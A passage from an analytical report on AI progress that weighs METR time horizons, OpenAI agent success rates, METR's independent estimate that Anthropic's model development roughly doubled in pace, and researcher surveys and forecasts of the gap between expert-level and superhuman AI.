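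Patel argues that those abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value an idea like group theory or the Cartesian grid more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies care mainly about what works, so a system that worked through possible training methods as it now works through conjectures would be enormously valuable to them. He adds that fifteen years of progress in deep learning needed little new theory.

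Ord and Patel can both be right, because Ord is describing mathematics and Patel is describing AI research. Patel's argument gives a reason to expect AI to become superhuman at AI research early. It gives less reason to expect AI to master law, diplomacy or management early, because much of the work in those fields is deciding what the problem is. There, he relies on automated researchers to improve AI's skills.

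Ord's observation is also evidence about how well skills carry over from one task to another. If great skill at proving theorems hasn't yet made AI good at choosing questions in mathematics, we should expect that skill to help even less with choosing questions in politics. The evidence is fairly weak, because mathematicians may need decades to see whether a new field was worth opening, and AI could get better at choosing questions for some time before anyone noticed.

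In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* described the best systems as unable to reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. Since then, AI has gone from failing most research-level mathematics problems to proving famous conjectures, but the ShellBench results suggest that it still can't reliably manage a calendar and a pile of bills. Newer models don't always improve across the board. Zvi, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. This is one heavy user's opinion, but such complaints should be rare if skills strongly tend to rise together.

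### Tests of judgement in AI research

AI research includes both checkable and uncheckable work, so it offers a more direct test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

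A second OpenAI report, in November, measured how often agents finished such work without human help. The table combines figures from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work | Completed without help (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
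| Communication | 69 |
| Analysis | 58 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Writing software that runs and serves models | 25 |

This order suggests that checkability alone doesn't determine how good AI is at a task. Agents do worst at serving software, even though engineers can test whether it works and how fast it runs, and much better at writing reports, which have no comparable test of quality. The software tasks may be harder or longer, or people may accept a mediocre report more readily than a server that crashes. TechRadar notes that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, so success rates may overstate performance most where results are hardest to check.

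OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers on the initial training credited people with every central idea and said models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers on the initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. According to Infobae, others complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", while one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. People may misremember where an idea began, but the change is worth watching because the two models were released only about ten weeks apart.

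METR, which is outside the AI companies, tested models' judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's earlier measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged how useful the designs were. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised by the results and called for much more work of this kind. Two tasks are too few to measure how far AI is behind people, but Patel's argument requires AI to do nearly all AI research, and that includes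 designing evaluations.

Another METR experiment tested AI models on research that is open-ended but perfectly checkable. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026 they made 82 improvements and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each 1 per cent of extra speed took them about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of computing, to improve on the record. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement, and the AI is better value only below it.

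The six horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent faster. At METR's estimated price, people with $10,000 would have made it about 4 per cent faster. The project's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the AI's ideas were usable in principle but found many of them unoriginal.

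So AI can be worse than experts at research even when results are judged by timing them. Patel expects persistence to overcome this, and METR's interviews partly support him, since the volunteers had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A cheap system that tries many more ideas could eventually outperform them. The human cost estimate is very uncertain, and the experiment predates GPT-6 Astra.

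### What time horizons measure

Much of the case for rapid progress rests on METR's *time horizons*. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time that people typically take over tasks which the model completes half of the time. METR first times people with suitable expertise, then has the model attempt the same tasks, most of them in software. It fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

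success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra has reached a horizon of about one working week and that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

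The success rate makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures make *k* about 0.58, and the formula then gives rough horizons for stricter standards:

| Success rate | Length of task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
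|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | About 2 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The last two rows extrapolate well beyond METR's published horizons and may be too pessimistic. They still illustrate Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent is a low bar and that nobody has comparable data for 95 or 99 per cent. He also points out that a programmer's real job may involve overseeing projects for months or years.

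Whether a 50 per cent success rate is low depends on the task. If an automatic test can identify a correct solution, five independent attempts will produce at least one success 97 per cent of the time, so a company can get reliable work from an unreliable model. If nobody can easily identify the right answer, extra attempts help much less, and the horizons at 80 per cent and above are more relevant. The same model may therefore be as useful as an expert programmer for well-tested code but much less useful than an expert adviser.

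METR's tasks differ from real work in ways that favour AI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task automatically, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake severely. Witkin also criticises the people METR timed as a very small sample drawn from METR's own peers. Recent measurements are imprecise too, because the best models solve most of METR's hardest tasks. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

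A time horizon also doesn't compare a model's success rate with an expert's. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, but a model's horizon would be the same whether experts completed 60 or 95 per cent of the 12-hour tasks. The horizon shows how quickly AI is improving, but not when it matches an expert.

### Benchmark horizons and real work

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares these horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026 on the work their researchers give to agents. At 80 per cent success, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Projecting METR's results forward with the Epoch Capabilities Index gives horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario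 overestimated both companies' horizons more than 100-fold.

Some of the discrepancy is unsurprising. METR times generally skilled people, and estimated that someone who knows the particular field well might be up to ten times as fast. *AI 2027* was written with this in mind and warned that real work might differ from the benchmark. Even after allowing for a factor of ten, real horizons would be three or four times shorter than expected, which is still a large gap.

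A constant discrepancy between benchmarks and real work would delay both thresholds equally and hardly change the time between them. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, AI would reach both thresholds about 20 months later than the benchmarks suggest. The gap gets longer only if horizons grow more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. Naam says they do, and that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

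OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13 to 35 per cent. If we take the middle of each range and draw METR's kind of curve through each month's two points, we get these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Time to double |
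|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80 per cent horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the pattern supports Naam, though it also limits his conclusion. At 50 per cent, progress in real work was only slightly slower than the four-month doubling on METR's benchmark, but at 80 per cent it was several times slower. OpenAI's agents learned to complete longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

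Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The figures exaggerate progress if researchers have learned what agents are good at, but understate it if they now trust agents with harder work. We also don't know how often a human engineer with the same instructions would finish without asking for help, so 80 per cent may be too strict a standard for expert level.

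Naam's evidence is therefore strongest for work that is hard to check, because only dependable systems can replace experts there. When work is easy to check, a company can try again after a failure, so the faster trend at 50 per cent is the better guide.

### Where present systems stand

The table rates the best general-purpose systems of late 2026 against typical people, experts and the best experts in each of eight fields. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence covered so far.

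| Field | Level | Main evidence | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | About the best experts | Proofs of famous open problems | Few cases, and an expert steered some of the work |
| Closed science questions | Expert | General-Purpose AI Policy Lab | Few human scores, no model after GPT-5 |
| Code with automatic tests | Expert, at tasks lasting hours | METR's time horizons | Wide error margins and artificial tasks |
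| AI research | Expert at some parts, lower at choosing directions | OpenAI's success rates, METR's tests | OpenAI's own figures, with no human success rates |
| Designing tests and judging arguments | Below expert | METR's November tests | Only two tasks |
| Everyday computer tasks | Typical person at best | ShellBench, OSWorld 2.0 | No human scores on the same tasks |
| Writing prose | Below expert | Zvi's assessment | One critic's opinion |
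| Long professional projects | Probably below expert | Agents' Last Exam | No human scores |

Everyday computer tasks are the hardest to rate. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, and computer science students scored 72.4 per cent on the original OSWorld with software they didn't know. The two versions contain different tasks, so these scores are a poor basis for comparing the model with the students. Results can also depend heavily on the software around a model. On ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56 per cent of the time in one software environment and 38.1 per cent in another. A model may therefore fall on either side of a threshold depending on the tools its user chooses.

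The prose rating is the least certain. Zvi calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing, but he is comparing it with writing he admires, and a typical person writes much worse than that. Management isn't in the table because experiments such as the AI-run café haven't yet provided a comparison with human managers.

The ratings support Aguirre's judgement that AI is human-competitive across a wide range of tasks, with reservations about its dependability in daily life. AI is also expert-competitive under his 2024 definition, which requires only some subset of tasks. It has met that standard since 2025 at the latest, when general-purpose models matched experts on closed technical questions, so under that definition the gap between the two thresholds has already lasted more than a year. The 2025 definition requires expert-level performance on most intellectual tasks. Nobody has shown that AI achieves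 this, and the results on judgement and long projects suggest that it doesn't, so under that definition the gap probably hasn't begun. AI plausibly matches the best experts in only one of the eight fields, so no present system is close to matching them at nearly everything.

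## How much AI now speeds up AI research

How soon AI matches the best experts at nearly everything depends partly on how much it already speeds up its own development. Until late 2026 most of the evidence came from AI companies, which have a financial interest in how fast their models seem to improve. On 5 November METR, the non-profit behind the time horizons, published an outside estimate based on Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, at least on well-specified tasks.

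### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not test any unreleased model themselves.

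Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models were especially useful. Three of these models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR dated such models by the day most employees could start using them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Dating models by their release would have left these out, even though a model can help build its successor before the public hears of it.

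Anthropic measures ability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, so Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Other ways of doing the calculation gave different answers:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
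|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's 1.7 is lower than METR's 1.9 because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

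The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. As Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. One such assumption is how difficulty is distributed across tasks. If a new model solves 50 tasks that its predecessor failed, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder those tasks are than the ones its predecessor solved. Changing this assumption moved METR's estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

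METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with other developers is probably misleading.

Most of the METR team members who worked on the assessment thought the doubling likely, but they were not unanimous. According to METR's summary, a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The finding is more credible because METR's researchers reached it after seeing the internal data, against their own expectations.

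### Why the index may mislead

The index consists largely of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledges the acceleration might be limited to these tasks. This matters a great deal for the time between expert-competitive and generally superhuman AI. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast at programming and mathematics but no faster at management, they will match the best experts at programming sooner, but it will take them as long as before to match the best experts at nearly everything.

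Anthropic's models may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. And Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly *saturated*, meaning the best models already solve most of the tasks, which leaves fewer tasks to distinguish between strong models.

METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. It notes in its summary that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. The newest models also made a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a single jump. Zvi writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate.

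### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic might have improved its models faster for reasons other than AI assistance. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

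If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. With the same 80 per cent share, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.2 if the present pace is 1.3, and by about 2.1 if it is 3. METR's estimates are therefore compatible with anything from a modest benefit from AI to more than a doubling.

Most of this benefit seems to come from AI helping people work faster. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life",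 which METR took to mean that such contributions could come soon.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The full report estimated how much computing power, data and algorithms each contributed to the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that breakdown, which they would most need to judge whether the acceleration will last.

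Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and so increase the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace "in the coming weeks".

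The reason is plausible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Even with access to the redacted evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of it. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also depends on companies for access, and admits that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. But it has criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's February risk report and found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no".

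### What Anthropic and OpenAI report themselves

Anthropic's published estimates were more cautious than METR's. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 in the private version, which METR read, and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private report's main indicators that progress had accelerated 1.97-fold, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but still found no sustained doubling.

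These statements contradict METR's less than they seem to. Anthropic's test is whether AI itself has doubled the pace of progress. On METR's central figures, the pace has doubled, but AI's own contribution is about 1.7-fold. A small change in either figure would put AI's contribution above twofold, so the company's safety policy depends more on the difference between "less than two" and "two" than the measurements can support.

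In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

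Anthropic also publishes the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even if they are right, they can't account for a doubling of research speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work in no time and people did the rest at the old speed, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The rest of the speed-up must come from AI helping with work that people lead, which fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR.

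Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates the share anyway and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. But Claude could lead most of the research while people still make a few slow decisions that everything else depends on.

OpenAI's success rates for its research agents don't measure how much the agents speed up improvements to its models, because they don't account for how important the tasks are or how long people spend checking the results. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

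### Why twelve times can mean two

In October 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimates came from emoji reactions to informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR estimated that AI was making the company's progress about 2 times as fast. The 12 and the 2 could both be roughly right, because the staff were estimating their own productivity and METR was estimating the company's progress.

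AI can speed up work more than it raises the work's value, because some of the tasks it speeds up matter little. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them 3 times as fast at the median but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it without AI. METR also examined seven respondents who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. It found public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

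People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's experiment of early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but repeating the experiment has become difficult. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the gain.

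Even if AI really made each researcher more productive, the company would not speed up by the same factor. The Redwood Research post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold individual gain as one where the company would be equally happy to lose AI altogether and have every employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached this level when its staff first reported a fourfold gain.

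Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates the individual gain from code output instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, the gain under a standard economic model is the growth in code raised to the power of 0.5, which is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI tends to write longer code than people do. If the code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the gain falls to 2.1. Kwa's colleagues disagree with some of his assumptions, especially because much of the extra code may be barely useful.

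To get from individuals to the company, Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Greenblatt. If computing power for experiments does not change, research speeds up by the individual gain raised to the power of 0.55. The models themselves speed up even less, because they also improve through larger training runs. Suppose, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, that half of past progress came from more computing power and half from software. METR found no faster growth in training compute, so only the software half speeds up:

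pace of progress = ½ + ½ × (individual gain)^0.55

| Gain for each researcher | Speed of research | Pace of the models' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times (Kwa, allowing for longer code) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.8 times (Kwa, without that allowance) | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 7.4 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times (Anthropic's polls) | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

So a company whose researchers really were 12 times as productive might improve its models only two and a half times as fast. The polls probably overstate the gain, but METR is right that they are consistent with a doubling. Kwa's figures imply less acceleration than METR measured, which would make sense if newer models help more or if hiring and other factors caused some of the acceleration. The exponent is a guess, and the calculation leaves out delays such as waiting for a training run to finish.

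### Whether the loop sustains itself

Doubling the pace of research is not enough to create a self-sustaining loop. If a company gives its researchers a tool that doubles their speed but never improves, the company will make discoveries twice as fast for a while, then slow down as ideas get harder to find. The loop sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset this growing difficulty without more chips or staff. Anthropic was adding both during the period METR studied.

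The test that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026 multiplies the returns to research (1), the index points gained from a 2.7-fold rise in software efficiency (6.5) and the extra research effort per point (9 per cent). The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

1 × 6.5 × 0.09 ≈ 0.6

The loop would therefore have to be about 1.7 times as strong. The 9 per cent figure is based on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. METR's estimate of the pace can now replace that reported gain.

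If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI has raised the pace from 1 to 1.8. If half of the earlier pace came from growth in computing power, and that growth did not speed up, AI has raised software's contribution from 0.5 to 1.3, a factor of 2.6. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is a compound increase of about 6 per cent per point, so the product is 6.5 × 0.06, or about 0.4.

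This assumes that twice as much research effort makes software progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate each other's work, effort must have risen more to produce the same acceleration. The last column of the table adjusts for this using the exponent of 0.6 from Davidson and Houlden's growth model.

| METR's estimate of the pace | Factor by which AI speeds up software progress | Strength of the loop, no duplication | Strength of the loop, with duplication |
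|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 times | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.05 |

Only the most extreme case passes the test, and it does so narrowly. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic's newest internal models probably score well above Opus 4.8, which would spread the same benefit over more points. They may also be too low, because an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. AI's benefit was close to zero at the start of that range, and METR attributes much of the acceleration in late 2025 to other causes. If AI's whole benefit came with the last eight points, the loop's present strength would be about twice the figures in the table, and METR's central estimate would pass the test only with duplication.

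In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September 2026, Naam argued that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself. If he means strength in the same sense as Cunningham and colleagues, his figure corresponds to 0.1 to 0.2 in the table, close to the result for METR's lowest estimate. METR's central estimate implies that the feedback would have to be only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as strong. Naam wrote before METR published its analysis of Anthropic's unreleased models, which strengthened the evidence for acceleration. His estimate is still nearly right if one uses METR's figure of 1.4, which includes all developers.

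METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details. A shortage of chips for large experiments, the sceptics' main concern, might take more than a year to appear.

The loop can shorten the gap between the two thresholds even if it doesn't sustain itself. If the gap would have lasted ten years at Anthropic's earlier pace, a permanent doubling of that pace would cut it to five, provided it applied to every kind of task. If AI improved no faster than before at managing projects or judging research directions, the gap could still last ten years.

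## What forecasters say about the length of the gap

Forecasts of the time between AI that rivals human professionals and AI that far surpasses them range from a few months to more than 50 years. They vary partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they measure the gap between different levels of ability. None of them uses exactly Aguirre's two thresholds.

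### Surveys of researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked about the gap directly. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The survey defined *high-level machine intelligence* as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents estimated the chance that, within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival, some machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10 per cent and 75 per cent. Someone who gave those answers would expect even odds of such a machine after roughly 11 to 19 years, depending on how the probability rises between the two dates.

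This period starts lower than the gap, because a typical human is a lower standard than an expert. It probably also ends later, since AI can match the best experts without greatly surpassing them. The answers therefore tend to overestimate the gap. They also varied a lot between groups:

| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
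| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |

The overall figure is 75 per cent largely because over 40 per cent of the sample came from the AGI conferences, whose attendees already believed in building general AI. At least half of the most-cited authors gave superintelligence a 50 per cent chance or less within 30 years. They are among the clearest examples of experts who took a long gap seriously.

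AI Impacts began a much larger series of surveys in 2016 and kept nearly all the questions the same until at least 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The surveys also use the term high-level machine intelligence, but they apply it to far more capable AI, defined as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of such machines existing. These machines would already be roughly at the upper threshold, so the forecast is mostly about what happens after the gap.

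AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, and of machines being able to do every occupation by 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, so most of the 56-year difference presumably comes from how AI Impacts worded the questions, and it is not a forecast of any gap. AI Impacts itself isn't sure why the difference is so large.

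In a smaller survey in October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI and superintelligence would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent thought that AGI already existed, but only 5.9 per cent thought that superintelligence did. At least 16 per cent must therefore believe that AGI exists and superintelligence doesn't. Because the survey asked about the two separately, it doesn't show how long these respondents expect the gap to last.

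### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a question on the interval itself, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021). In July 2025 the median of 320 forecasters was 29.9 months. The median alone is a poor summary, because the combined forecast put a quarter of the probability on less than about eight months and another quarter on more than ten years, including 12 per cent on more than 50 years.

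"Weak AGI" is a low bar. One system has to pass a text-based Turing-style test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. Superintelligence has to match the best humans at every task that people could do in 2021, including physical ones. The forecast interval therefore begins well before AI is expert at most tasks, and it may end after AI has matched the best experts at nearly all intellectual work. A forecaster who thinks robots will be slow to learn physical skills such as football could forecast a long interval and still expect a short gap between expert-competitive and generally superhuman AI.

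The median Metaculus forecast of the gap was 42.2 months in November 2024 and 32.6 months in October 2025. In a similar Metaculus question from 2020, the gap ends with the arrival of a superintelligent "oracle", which only has to answer questions. Its median was shorter, as one would expect, at 19.1 months in February 2025 and 22.4 months that October. Over the same eight months, the upper quartile rose from about 8 years to 13. These figures come from a few hundred forecasters, who have not yet been able to check their forecasts of the gap against an outcome.

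### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within one year, and a 60 per cent chance within three years. The project's model, with his parameters, gave 26 and 43 per cent. He raised both figures because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought a company with abundant AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments.

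*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives median estimates for the same period of about two years from Lifland and one from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also worked on *AI 2027*. That period starts near Aguirre's 2024 threshold and ends above the generally superhuman level.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In August, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was below 4 per cent under even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance, depending on the forecaster, that top-human-expert-dominating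 AI, the milestone closest to generally superhuman AI, will exist before 2028.

They dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
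| Extend the growth in AI's benefit per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures model and keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of the methods depend on the same recent data from Anthropic, so the close agreement is less impressive than it looks. The last result also moves later if the simulations must match both the November figure and a 1.2-fold speed-up from AI in May 2026, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly up to November than in a typical simulation that matches only November. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and called their explanation of the old model's failure highly preliminary.

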